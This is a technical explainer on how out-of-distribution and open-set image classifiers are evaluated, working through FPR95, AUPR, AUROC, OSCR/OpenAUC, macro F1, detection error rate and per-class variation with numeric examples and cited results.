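Here t is the highest threshold that accepts at least 95% of known images. Accepting four of the five known images would give only 80%, so the system has to accept all five. That makes t 0.60, which also accepts two of the five unknown images, so FPR95 is 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would reject one known image and reduce the number of unknown images accepted from two to one.

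*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines FPR95 in this way and also reports detection error, the lowest error rate that any threshold achieves if known and unknown images are equally common. In the example, detection error is 20%, because thresholds of 0.80 and 0.60 each produce two errors in ten images.

### AUPR depends on the mix of images

AUPR is the area under a curve of precision against recall. If the evaluator treats unknown images as the positive class, meaning the class to be found, then

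precision = unknown images rejected / all images rejected

recall = unknown images rejected / all unknown images

A common way to calculate the area is to go through the images from the lowest score upwards, note the precision at each unknown image, and average these values. The three lowest-scoring images are all unknown, so precision is 1 at each. The image at 0.70 is the fourth unknown among the five lowest-scoring images, so precision there is 4/5. The image at 0.97 is the fifth unknown among the nine lowest, so precision there is 5/9. The average is 87.1%.

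If the test had ten times as many known images, with ten at each of the five known scores, AUROC and FPR95 would stay at 80% and 40%, because they use shares calculated separately for known and unknown images. But precision would drop from 4/5 to 4/14 at 0.70, and from 5/9 to 5/45 at 0.97. AUPR would fall to 67.9%, even though the detector had not changed.

The chance level changes too. Random scores reject known and unknown images at the same rate, so precision stays close to the unknown share of the test set at every threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues treated unknown images as positive when they evaluated classifiers on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50. They compared its 2,000 images with the 10,000 validation images of 200 known classes, so chance was 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%. The table shows how chance would change with a different number of known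 images.

| Known images | Unknown images | Chance, unknown as positive | Chance, known as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 16.67% | 83.33% |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 3.85% | 96.15% |

One vision transformer reached an AUPR of 24.8% on ImageNet-O. That is better than chance with 10,000 known images, but it would be far below chance with 2,000. Anyone who reports AUPR should therefore also give the numbers of known and unknown images.

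*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) recommends AUPR as especially informative when unknown images are rare. This is reasonable if they are also rare in the test set. But Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, point out that unknown images often outnumber known ones in the OpenOOD test sets. They consider this unrealistic, so they report only measures that don't depend on the proportion of unknown images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on simulated control tasks rather than images, makes AUROC its main measure and AUPR a secondary one.

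### Authors disagree on which class is positive

With known images as the positive class, precision becomes the known share of the accepted images. Franc and colleagues write it as

precision = (1 − π) × T / ((1 − π) × T + π × F)

where π is the unknown share of the test set, T is the share of known images accepted and F is the share of unknown images accepted. At the threshold of 0.80, T is 0.8 and F is 0.2. With five images of each kind, π is 0.5 and precision is 80%. With ten times as many known images, π is 1/11 and precision rises to 97.6%.

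For the original ten images, AUPR is 78.6% when known images are positive and precision is averaged over them, and 87.1% when unknown images are positive. With ten times as many known images, the first figure rises to 97.1% and the second falls to 67.9%. An evaluator could therefore make the same detector look better or worse by adding known images, depending on which version of AUPR they report.

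Both conventions are in current use. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) treats known images as positive, and *MorphSNN* (2026) treats unknown ones as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that some papers don't specify the positive class.

The choice of positive class can also change what FPR95 means. In *MorphSNN*, it is the share of known images that the system rejects when its threshold is set to reject 95% of unknown ones. For the ten images, the system would have to reject the unknown image at 0.97 and could accept only the known image at 0.99, so this version of FPR95 is 80%, twice the usual figure. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, also treats unknown images as positive but still sets the threshold on 95% of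 the known ones. Stating the positive class is therefore not enough to identify the measure, and authors should write out which images the system accepts or rejects.

AUROC avoids this problem. Reversing the classes and the direction of the score leaves the same pairs in the right order.

### Equal AUROC with different errors

Suppose a second detector gives the known images scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, and the unknown images scores of 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. Four known images score higher than every unknown image, and the fifth scores lower than all of them. AUROC is again 20/25, but the other measures are very different from the first detector's.

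| Measure | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 80% | 80% |
| Unknown images accepted when at least 95% of known are accepted (usual FPR95) | 40% | 100% |
| Known images rejected when at least 95% of unknown are rejected (*MorphSNN*'s FPR95) | 80% | 20% |
| AUPR, unknown as positive | 87.1% | 71.0% |
| AUPR, known as positive | 78.6% | 90.0% |

The first detector gives one unknown image a very high score, and the second gives one known image a very low score. The usual FPR95 is much worse for the second detector, because the system must accept that last known image and so accepts every unknown image too. *MorphSNN*'s version is better for the second detector by an equally large margin. The two versions of AUPR also rank the detectors in opposite orders.

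Real detectors show the same effect. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour score and the energy score on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the set of unknown photographs found inside ImageNet's validation set. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

| Network | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Energy | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 81.4% |
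| EVA02-L | Energy | 68.9% | 67.2% |
| EVA02-L | Nearest neighbours | 78.3% | 75.3% |

With ConvNeXt-B, the two scores have the same AUROC, but the nearest-neighbour score accepts over ten percentage points more of the unknown images at the 95% threshold. With EVA02-L, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC is 9.4 points better, but its FPR95 is 8.1 points worse.

AUROC suits a general comparison of scores before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds nobody would use, such as one that rejects half of the known images. FPR95 suits a product that has to answer nearly every legitimate request, such as an app that names garden plants. A system that sorts food for safety might instead have a strict limit on how many unknown objects it accepts, and its evaluator should measure how many known items it rejects at that limit.

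AUPR with unknown images as positive is relevant when people review what the system rejects. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 incoming images are unknown and a detector has an FPR95 of 20%. It rejects 80 of the unknown images and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 known ones. Only 14% of the rejected images are unknown, so the reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms. AUPR with known images as positive is more relevant when the accepted images go into a collection that should contain few unknown images. Both versions average over many thresholds, so an evaluator who knows the threshold and the proportion of unknown images in use should report precision at those values.

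Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that none of these measures considers how far apart the scores are. A detector that gives all known images 0.51 and all unknown ones 0.49 has an AUROC of 100%, but a small error in choosing the threshold would ruin it. Their alternative, AUTC, averages the two error rates over every threshold from 0 to 1. For scores in that range, it works out to

AUTC = (1 − average known score + average unknown score) / 2

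Lower AUTC values are better. The first detector's average scores are 0.848 and 0.554, so its AUTC is 35.3%. Halving all ten scores would raise it to about 43%, even though halving the threshold too would leave every decision unchanged. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes AUTC.

Their own comparison of the ODIN score with SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between images, shows how much this can matter. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset and TinyImageNet as the unknown one, ODIN accepted 4.3% of unknown images at the 95% threshold and SNGP accepted 14.1%. Yet SNGP had the better (lower) AUTC, 26.4% against 33.6%. AUTC is useful for flagging thresholds that may be fragile, but it is a poor basis for ranking methods whose scores have different scales.

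### Sampling error

A test uses a limited number of images, and another sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. If the threshold is fixed and the images are independent, the standard error of FPR95 is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured FPR95 and n is the number of unknown images. The lowest FPR95 of any supervised classifier on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 64.4%, with 655 images. The standard error is √(0.644 × 0.356 / 655), or 1.87 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 3.7 points, so it runs from 60.7% to 68.1%.

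Rozumnyi and colleagues checked the effect of sample size by testing eight networks on 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other test sets. The average over the subsets was always within 0.13 points of the result on the full set, so using a small test set doesn't bias the result. Averaged over the 14 sets, the standard deviation between subsets was 1.4 to 1.8 points, depending on the network. The subsets mostly preserved the overall ranking of the 21 scores.

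The threshold adds uncertainty because the evaluator estimates it from a sample of known images. Suppose that, near the threshold, accepting one more percentage point of the known images also means accepting three more points of the unknown ones. With the 48,365 known images in this test, the true share accepted has a standard error of only 0.1 points. This adds 0.3 points of uncertainty to FPR95 and barely changes the interval. With 1,000 known images, the threshold would add about 2.1 points, and the interval would widen from ±3.7 to ±5.5 points.

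When two detectors are tested on the same images, the difference between them depends only on the images where they disagree, so overlapping intervals don't settle whether they differ. On the network where the best score had an FPR95 of 64.4%, the second-best had 67.2%, a difference of 2.8 points or about 18 images. If the two scores disagreed on 5% of the images, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±1.7 points, and the lead would probably be real. If they disagreed on 20%, the interval would be about ±3.4 points, and the lead could be chance. Evaluators should publish each detector's decision on every image so that others can do this calculation.

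The 64.4% is also the lowest of 168 results (eight networks with 21 scores each). The lowest of many uncertain results is likely partly due to luck, so the same combination would probably do slightly worse on new images of the same kind.

The formula also assumes that images are independent, which is doubtful when a test set has many photographs of each class. For a detector with an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO's 5,879 images, the formula gives an interval of about one point either way. But NINCO has 64 classes, and a detector's error rate can differ greatly between them. If the FPR95 of individual classes had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 64 classes would have a standard error of 3.1 points, or an interval of about six points either way. The narrower interval applies to new photographs of the same classes, and the wider one to new classes of a similar kind.

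### Training runs and class splits

FPR95 also depends on the network's random starting weights and the order of its training images, so retraining the network may change it. Testing one trained network on more photographs can't measure this variation, so an evaluator has to train several networks and report the spread in FPR95.

Suppose that FPR95 varies between training runs with a standard deviation of three points, and that each run uses the same 655 test images. Averaging three runs reduces the standard error from training to 3/√3, or 1.7 points. Averaging doesn't reduce the 1.87 points from the choice of images, because the images are the same in every run. The combined standard error is √(1.7² + 1.87²), or about 2.5 points, which gives an interval of about five points either way. More training runs would reduce only the error from training.

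Methods that need no training can also vary between runs. EOE uses a language model to suggest categories that might appear as unknowns, then gives the names to a vision-language model. Rozumnyi and colleagues generated 30 such lists, and the average FPR95 over eight models had a standard deviation of 7.8 points between lists, about four times the standard error from testing only 655 images. When they used NegLabel with lists of easily confused names for each known class, the standard deviation between lists was only 1.0 to 1.5 points for each model, so a single run would be far less trustworthy for EOE than for NegLabel.

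In small-dataset tests, results also vary with the choice of known and unknown classes, as they did across Neal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 splits. Because each split needed a newly trained network, some of that variation probably came from training. An evaluator can separate the two sources by training several networks on each split and comparing the variation within splits with the variation between them.

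### Ignoring the names of accepted images

AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR don't measure whether the classifier labels accepted images correctly. Spratling points out that a system could reject unknown classes accurately, give every accepted image a random label, and still score highly. Some researchers also report closed-set accuracy, but he objects that they measure it without rejecting any images, whereas a deployed system would apply its rejection threshold to known images too.

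Franc and colleagues show that the problem also occurs in less extreme cases. In a simulation with three known classes, they compared several confidence scores using the same classifier. The score that best separated known from unknown inputs had an AUROC of 88%, and the classifier misnamed 15.7% of the accepted known inputs. A second score, which also reflected how likely the classifier was to be wrong, had a slightly lower AUROC of 86%, but the classifier misnamed only 14.3% of the accepted known inputs. Both scores accepted 70% of known inputs.

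They also tested on real images, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown classes. Each score accepts 80% of the known images, and the table gives the error rate among those accepted.

| Score | AUROC | Accepted known images misnamed |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.1% | 0.68% |
| ViM | 87.2% | 1.23% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.6% | 0.67% |

ViM and MSP have almost equal AUROC, but ViM accepts nearly twice as many misnamed images. The nearest-neighbour score has the best AUROC and the lowest error rate, so a score can reject unknown classes well without accepting more misnamed images. All three error rates are low because classifiers name most CIFAR-10 images correctly. The difference could matter more on a harder dataset.

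Measuring rejection on its own isolates the ability to detect unknown classes. A combined measure can improve because either the classifier or the confidence score got better, and a developer needs to know which. When several confidence scores use the same fixed classifier, AUROC and FPR95 show which score better separates unknown classes from known ones. Some applications also don't need the class names, such as a camera that collects pictures of unfamiliar species for an expert to identify.

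This defence works for comparing confidence scores, but not for choosing a complete system. Even with a fixed classifier, different scores, such as ViM and MSP, accept different known images, and the user sees the class names the classifier assigns to the accepted images. An evaluator recommending a system also has to count the known images it both accepts and names correctly.

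## Measuring naming and rejection together

A system that separates known from unknown images perfectly but names the known ones at random still has an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0%. To catch this failure, an evaluator has to count the known images that a system both accepts and names correctly.

### The OSCR curve

The most common way to do this is the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which Dhamija, Günther and Boult introduced in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018). They adapted it from a curve used in face recognition, where a system has to identify enrolled people and reject strangers. It plots two rates as the threshold t falls:

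CCR(t) = known images that score t or more and have the correct name / all known images

FPR(t) = unknown images that score t or more / all unknown images

CCR stands for correct classification rate. The curve differs from the ROC curve used to compute AUROC only in its height, because CCR doesn't count known images that are accepted but given the wrong name. At the lowest threshold the system accepts every image, so CCR equals closed-set accuracy.

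The ten images from the AUROC example show the difference. The known images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the unknown images score 0.97, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. Suppose the classifier assigns the wrong class to the known image that scores 0.95.

| Unknown images accepted | Lowest threshold that allows this | Known images accepted | Known images accepted and correctly named (CCR) |
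|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 80% | 60% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 100% | 80% |
| 100% | 0.20 | 100% | 80% |

As with AUROC, the area under the curve is the average of its heights at the five unknown images. The heights are now 1/5, 3/5, 4/5, 4/5 and 4/5, so the area is 16/25, or 64%, while AUROC is still 80%.

The area cannot exceed either AUROC or closed-set accuracy. A system with perfect rejection and 70% accuracy has an area of 70%, and so does one with perfect accuracy and an AUROC of 70%. An evaluator who reports the area should therefore also report the other two figures.

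### OpenAUC

*OpenAUC* (2022) gives the area a simpler interpretation. The area is the probability that, for one known and one unknown image drawn at random, the classifier names the known image correctly and gives it the higher confidence score. In the example, the correctly named images at 0.99, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 score higher than 5, 4, 4 and 3 of the five unknown images, and the misnamed image adds no pairs. The total is 16 of 25 pairs, which is the same 64%.

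The original OSCR curve used the class probabilities both to name an image and to decide whether to accept it. OpenAUC also covers systems that calculate the rejection score separately. Later papers draw OSCR curves for such systems too, so "OSCR" and "OpenAUC" now usually refer to the same number.

Multiplying accuracy by AUROC also gives 64% here, but the product can miss differences that OpenAUC captures. If the misnamed image were the one at 0.60, OpenAUC would rise to 17/25, or 68%, while the product would stay at 64%. This second system gives one more correct answer than the first at every threshold above 0.60 and up to 0.95, and the same number at all others. *OpenAUC* proves that no formula using only accuracy and AUROC can reflect this kind of difference.

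The pairwise form can also serve as a training target. *OpenAUC* trained networks to name known images correctly and to rank the correctly named ones above artificial unknowns, made by blending the features of two known classes. On TinyImageNet this gave an OpenAUC of 75.9%, compared with 74.0% when the ranking part of the training also included misnamed images. Each figure has a reported spread of about four points, so the difference is at most weak evidence that excluding misnamed images helps.

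Like AUROC, OpenAUC averages over all thresholds, including those that accept most unknown images. The OpenAUC paper acknowledges that this is a poor fit for self-driving cars, which must reject nearly all unknown objects, and suggests using only the part of the curve where few unknown images are accepted.

### Reading the curve at a fixed share of unknowns

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) reports CCR at fixed values of FPR. A user who can tolerate the system accepting one unknown image in a hundred as known can then look up what share of known images it would still name correctly.

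They tested several scores on the three ImageNet protocols that Palechor and colleagues had designed. The table compares two of them on P1, where the known classes are dogs and the unknown ones are non-animals. OpenMax, a method from Bendale and Boult, measures how far an image's features lie from the average for each likely class. It lowers the logits of classes that fit badly and adds a logit for "unknown". The last three columns give CCR when the system accepts 0.1%, 1% and 10% of unknown images.

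| Training | Score | AUROC | CCR at 0.1% | CCR at 1% | CCR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Largest logit | 96.9% | 14.2% | 50.3% | 65.6% |
| Softmax | OpenMax | 92.0% | 27.9% | 55.4% | 61.6% |
| Background | Largest logit | 96.8% | 2.3% | 48.0% | 64.6% |
| Background | OpenMax | 91.5% | 31.1% | 55.5% | 61.3% |
| Entropic | Largest logit | 97.9% | 21.1% | 49.6% | 67.3% |
| Entropic | OpenMax | 95.4% | 36.2% | 58.6% | 67.2% |

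The largest logit has a higher AUROC than OpenMax with every kind of training, and it also does slightly better when the system may accept 10% of unknown images. When the limit is 1% or less, OpenMax does better in every case. The contrast is greatest with background training, where the largest logit has an AUROC five points higher but names only 2.3% of known images at the strictest limit, against 31.1% for OpenMax. Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" the use of AUROC for open-set classification because it can lead to wrong conclusions, as it would here.

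Two things weaken the case for OpenMax. Bisgin and colleagues chose its settings by their total CCR at these same limits on validation images, while the largest logit has no settings to tune. Also, if each of the 166 unknown classes supplies 50 photographs, as in the ImageNet validation set, the strictest limit of 0.1% is only about eight images, so a few unusual ones could change the result considerably. The 1% column, with about 83 images, is more reliable.

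Some OSCR curves don't reach the strict limits. If 3% of unknown images have a softmax probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, no threshold can reject them without rejecting everything, so the curve starts at an FPR of 3%. MSP with softmax training has no result at the 0.1% limit on P2, the protocol with hunting dogs as known classes. Bisgin and colleagues argue that areas aren't comparable when curves start at different points, and that many papers don't explain how they calculated theirs. Counting tied pairs as half, as in the AUROC formula, produces a number but gives credit for thresholds that don't exist. Publishing the curve is better, with a logarithmic scale for FPR so that the strict limits are visible.

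### Macro F1 with "unknown" as an extra class

Another approach is to treat "unknown" as one more class and a rejection as a vote for it. For each class, F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly given this label + missed)

Macro F1 is the plain average over all classes, including "unknown". It requires a single threshold.

Suppose the known images at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 are cats and those at 0.95 and 0.80 are dogs. The classifier calls the dog at 0.95 a cat. The unknown image at 0.97 is a fox, which it calls a dog. With a threshold of 0.80, the system rejects the cat at 0.60 and the other four unknown images.

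- For cats, two are correct, one dog wrongly has the label, and the system misses one cat. F1 is 4/6, or 66.7%.
- For dogs, one is correct, the fox wrongly has the label, and the system misses one dog. F1 is 2/4, or 50%.
- For "unknown", four are correct, the system wrongly rejects one cat, and it misses the fox. F1 is 8/10, or 80%.

Macro F1 is the average of the three, 65.6%. The next table shows results for the same system and threshold when the test contains ten copies of each unknown image, or ten copies of each known one.

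| Known images | Unknown images | F1, cat | F1, dog | F1, unknown | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 50 | 66.7% | 15.4% | 87.9% | 56.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 66.7% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 57.8% |

With more unknown images, the system labels ten foxes "dog", which sharply lowers the precision of that class. With more known images instead, it rejects ten cats, and the precision of "unknown" drops sharply. Either change lowers macro F1 by eight or nine points, although every share on the OSCR curve stays the same. Macro F1 scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same numbers of known and unknown images.

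The F1 for "unknown" also has less effect on the average when there are more known classes. With 1,000 known classes, it is only one of 1,001 terms. Unknown images that the classifier accepts still lower the precision of the known classes, but if they are spread over many classes, each class's precision drops only a little.

An older version, the open-set F-score, leaves "unknown" out of the average altogether. *OpenAUC* shows how this can hide errors. Take a second system that rejects the dog at 0.95 but accepts the unknown image at 0.70 and calls it a cat. There is still one wrong "cat" and one missed dog, so the F1 for cats and dogs doesn't change, although the system now accepts two unknown images rather than one. Including the extra class lowers macro F1 from 65.6% to 58.9%, so in a small problem it does catch the error. (Bendale and Boult used an F-measure of their own for OpenMax,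 on a test that also contained fooling images.)

### The detection error rate

On the OSCR curve, a misnamed known image earns nothing whether the system accepts or rejects it. A user would usually prefer a rejection to a wrong answer. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, propose a measure that takes account of this. It follows the error rule, under which a system should accept exactly those images that it would name correctly:

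detection error rate = (correctly named images rejected + wrongly named images accepted) / all images

Every unknown image counts as wrongly named. On the ten images, three very different thresholds produce the same error rate.

| Threshold | CCR | Unknown images accepted | Detection error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 40% | 30% |

At 0.99, the three errors are all correct answers that the system withholds, and at 0.60 they are all wrong answers that it gives. The detection error rate adds the two kinds of error together with equal weight, while the OSCR curve shows the acceptance of unknown images separately.

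Giving the misnamed image a better (lower) confidence score also affects the two measures differently. Suppose a second scoring method gives that image 0.30 instead of 0.95 and leaves the other nine scores unchanged.

| Measure | Misnamed image scores 0.95 | Misnamed image scores 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 80% | 68% |
| Area under the OSCR curve | 64% | 64% |
| Detection error rate at a threshold of 0.80 | 30% | 20% |

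The second score would spare the user a wrong answer. Its AUROC is worse, its OSCR curve is the same, and only its detection error rate is better. For a system whose wrong answers do harm, such as one that helps with diagnosis, the detection error rate gives the most sensible comparison of the three. An evaluator who prefers the OSCR curve can capture the same difference by also reporting how many known images the classifier accepts but misnames.

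Zhu and colleagues found that this issue can reverse a ranking. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet against four sets of unknown images: iNaturalist, Places, SUN and Textures. When they counted all validation images as known, the FPR95 of MSP was 27.5% worse than that of GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. When they left out the images that the network misnamed, MSP was 16.6% better. MSP tends to give misnamed images low scores, which is helpful in practice, but under ordinary FPR95 the threshold has to be lowered until the system accepts most of them. The exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful because some of the four sets are heavily contaminated.

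The main experiment compared nine scores on 45 classifiers and eight test sets. Four of the test sets were the unknown sets above, and the other four showed known classes: the ImageNet validation set, a newer set of ordinary photographs, a set of corrupted images and a set of artistic renditions. Zhu and colleagues set each threshold to accept either 95% or 99% of the training images that the classifier named correctly. No score beat MSP consistently by a large margin. On VGG19, an older network, MSP had the lowest average error rate at the 99% threshold, 31.8% against 33.7% for ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values before computing a score. At the 95% threshold, ReAct had a lower error rate than MSP, 21.2% against 21.8%. ViM, which was among the leading scores on other networks, had an error rate of 57.6% on VGG19.

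These averages depend on the choice of test sets. On a set with only unknown images, a system that rejects everything has an error rate of zero, so adding more such sets favours scores that reject many images. Fixing the threshold on training images limits this effect. However, networks are usually more confident on training images than on new ones, so a "95%" threshold probably rejects more than 5% of the correct answers on new images.

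A more basic problem is that the detection error rate can favour a poor classifier. Suppose classifier A names 90 of 100 known images correctly and accepts all 100, for an error rate of 10%. Classifier B names only 50 correctly, accepts those 50 and rejects 45 of the other 50. Its error rate is 5%, even though it gives 40 fewer correct answers than A. B has the lower rate because it makes many mistakes that are easy to detect, and rejecting each one counts as a correct decision. The detection error rate is therefore best for comparing scores on one fixed classifier. Spratling reports the share of correct decisions instead and calls it the detection accuracy rate.

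### Averages over the known classes

All these measures combine the known classes into one figure or, at best, average over them. A system that names 60% of known images correctly might be about equally accurate on every class, or it might handle most classes well and reject nearly every image of a few. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) measured these differences between classes on ImageNet.

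They set one threshold for all classes, at which the system accepted 10% of unknown images, and calculated CCR separately for each of the 1,000 known classes. They summarised the spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If three classes had rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, the mean would be 60%, the standard deviation 30 points and the coefficient 0.5.

They also proposed a new score, GHOST, to reduce the spread. For each class, it uses the mean and standard deviation of every feature over the training images that the network named correctly. For a new image, it adds up how many standard deviations each feature lies from its mean for the predicted class. The score is the largest logit divided by this total. An image with a largest logit of 12 and a total of 600 scores 0.02, and one with the same logit and a total of 1,200 scores 0.01. Since the calculation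 uses each class's own standard deviations, a class whose photographs naturally vary a lot isn't penalised for it.

The table gives results for MAE-H, a large vision transformer. The last three columns show a second measure from the paper, F@C95, explained below.

| Unknown images | Coefficient: GHOST | Coefficient: MSP | Coefficient: largest logit | F@C95: GHOST | F@C95: MSP | F@C95: largest logit |
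|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Easy | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 53% | 64% | 64% |
| NINCO | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 35% | 51% | 51% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 17% | 39% | 39% |

On the Hard set, the areas under the OSCR curves are close, at 73% for GHOST and 69% for MSP. But the coefficient of variation for MSP is 0.60, which means the standard deviation between classes is 60% of the average rate. Rabinowitz and colleagues also compared the tenth of classes that the network names best with the tenth that it names worst. As the threshold rises, MSP's CCR stays high for the first group and falls much faster for the second. This is probably because classes with close relatives on the label list, such as similar breeds of dog, have to share softmax probability, so their images' scores fall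 below a common threshold sooner.

Chance explains little of this. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a class with a true rate of 50% would have a standard error of about seven points. That error would produce a coefficient of 0.14 even if all classes were equally easy. This is far below 0.60, but chance matters more for the lowest values in the table.

The coefficient also rises when the average rate falls, so it partly repeats what the OSCR curve shows. NNGuide, a score that compares an image with its nearest training images, has a coefficient of 2.28 on the Hard set. For rates between 0% and 100%, a coefficient that high is possible only if the mean is 16% or less. NNGuide therefore did badly on most classes there, which is a bigger problem than unfairness to some of them. Publishing the rate for every class, or at least for the worst tenth of classes, is more informative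 than publishing the coefficient alone. It would complement Bitterwolf and colleagues' advice to publish FPR95 for every unknown class.

F@C95 is the share of unknown images accepted when CCR is 95% of the classifier's closed-set accuracy. On the ten images, accuracy is 80%, so CCR must reach 76%. That requires a threshold of 0.60, which gives an F@C95 of 40%. In effect, F@C95 is FPR95 with the misnamed known images left out. Zhu and colleagues found that MSP did better than GradNorm on this same quantity. If the misnamed image scored 0.30, ordinary FPR95 would rise from 40% to 80%, but F@C95 would stay at 40%.

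A score that treats classes more evenly doesn't always reject unknown images better. On DenseNet-121, an older and less accurate network, GHOST again has the lowest coefficient on all four unknown sets, including 0.38 against 0.59 for MSP on the Easy set. But its F@C95 is worse than MSP's on three of the four, including 59% against 54% on the Easy set. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that GHOST assumes each feature follows a bell curve within a class, an assumption their tests rejected more often for DenseNet-121 than for the other networks. A developer using such a network would have to choose between treating classes more evenly and accepting fewer unknown images.

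### Choosing a measure

To choose a complete system, an evaluator should start with CCR at the share of unknown images that the application can tolerate accepting, then check the classes on which the system does worst. These rates still depend on thresholds set on the test images, whereas operational open-set accuracy uses a threshold that the evaluator fixes beforehand. The table lists the main measures and ways to improve each figure without improving the system's ability to recognise images.

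| Measure | What it rewards | What it ignores | How to improve it without better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC and FPR95 | Known images scoring above unknown ones | Whether the names are right | Give misnamed known images higher scores |
| Area under the OSCR curve, or OpenAUC | Correctly named images scoring above unknown ones | Whether the system accepts or rejects misnamed known images | Improve the order of scores at thresholds nobody would use |
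| CCR at a fixed share of accepted unknowns | Correct answers at one level of risk | Performance at other levels, and wrong names for known images | Choose the share after seeing the results |
| Macro F1 with "unknown" as a class | Correct labels and rejections, averaged by class | Other thresholds | Change the mix of known and unknown images |
| Detection error rate | Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones | How many right answers there are | Add unknown images that are easy to reject |
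| F@C95 | Rejecting unknown images while keeping 95% of right answers | The accuracy of the classifier | Use a weaker classifier that names only the easy images correctly |
| Coefficient of variation between classes | Similar rates for all known classes | Which classes do badly | Lower the rates of the best classes |

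## Combining several kinds of unknown input in one test set

A deployed classifier may receive photographs of unknown classes, meaningless patterns and damaged pictures of known classes. Some evaluators therefore build a mixed test set, which combines known-class images with two or more kinds of input that the system should reject. The overall score depends on how many images of each kind the set contains and which response the evaluator counts as correct for each.

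### The OpenMax test

Bendale and Boult built an early mixed test set of 80,000 images to evaluate OpenMax, their replacement for the softmax calculation.

| Kind of image | Number | Source | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 50,000 | ImageNet 2012 validation set | Accept and name |
| Unknown photographs | 15,000 | About 360 classes in the 2010 ImageNet competition but not the 2012 one | Reject |
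| Fooling images | 15,000 | Nguyen and colleagues' collection, 15 for each known class | Reject |

For each known class, OpenMax averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly, and fits a statistical curve to the 20 largest distances from that average. The curve gives the probability that a new image is too far from the average to belong to the class. OpenMax then reduces the image's ten highest logits, each by more if the image fits that class badly. The removed amounts add up to a logit for "unknown", and softmax turns all 1,001 logits into probabilities. The system rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

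Take a fox with logits of 2 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for horse. If OpenMax removes 20% of the cat logit and 60% of the dog logit, the three become 1.6, 1.6 and 1, and "unknown" gets 0.4 + 2.4 = 2.8. The probability of "unknown" is then 57% and that of "dog" 17%, so the system rejects the fox. (The formula printed in the paper does the opposite and leaves badly fitting images almost unchanged, so anyone reimplementing OpenMax should follow the description instead.)

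Bendale and Boult left out adversarially perturbed images, which are photographs altered in ways that people can hardly see but that make a network misclassify them. In one of their examples, the alteration makes the network label a hammerhead shark "scuba diver". OpenMax rejects this image because its logits don't fit the usual pattern for scuba divers. It would fail to reject a hammerhead altered to be classified as a great white shark, because the two sharks have similar patterns. The measured rejection rate would therefore be high if an evaluator picked pairs of classes at random and low if they picked the closest pairs. Bendale and Boult knew of no meaningful way to choose the pairs, so the result would mostly have reflected their choice.

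The same objection applies to the images they did include. Nobody knows how often a deployed classifier will receive a fooling image, and 15 per class is a convenient number rather than an estimate of that frequency.

### The results as counts

The network was AlexNet, which classifies about 57.1% of the 50,000 validation images correctly, or 28,550. On its own, it cannot reject images, so it gets all 30,000 unknown images wrong. Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than plain AlexNet, and 3,450 more than softmax with its best threshold. The other totals follow from these figures.

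| System | Images handled correctly | Share of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, accepting everything | 28,550 | 35.7% |
| Any system that rejects everything | 30,000 | 37.5% |
| Softmax with its best threshold | 34,947 | 43.7% |
| OpenMax | 38,397 | 48.0% |

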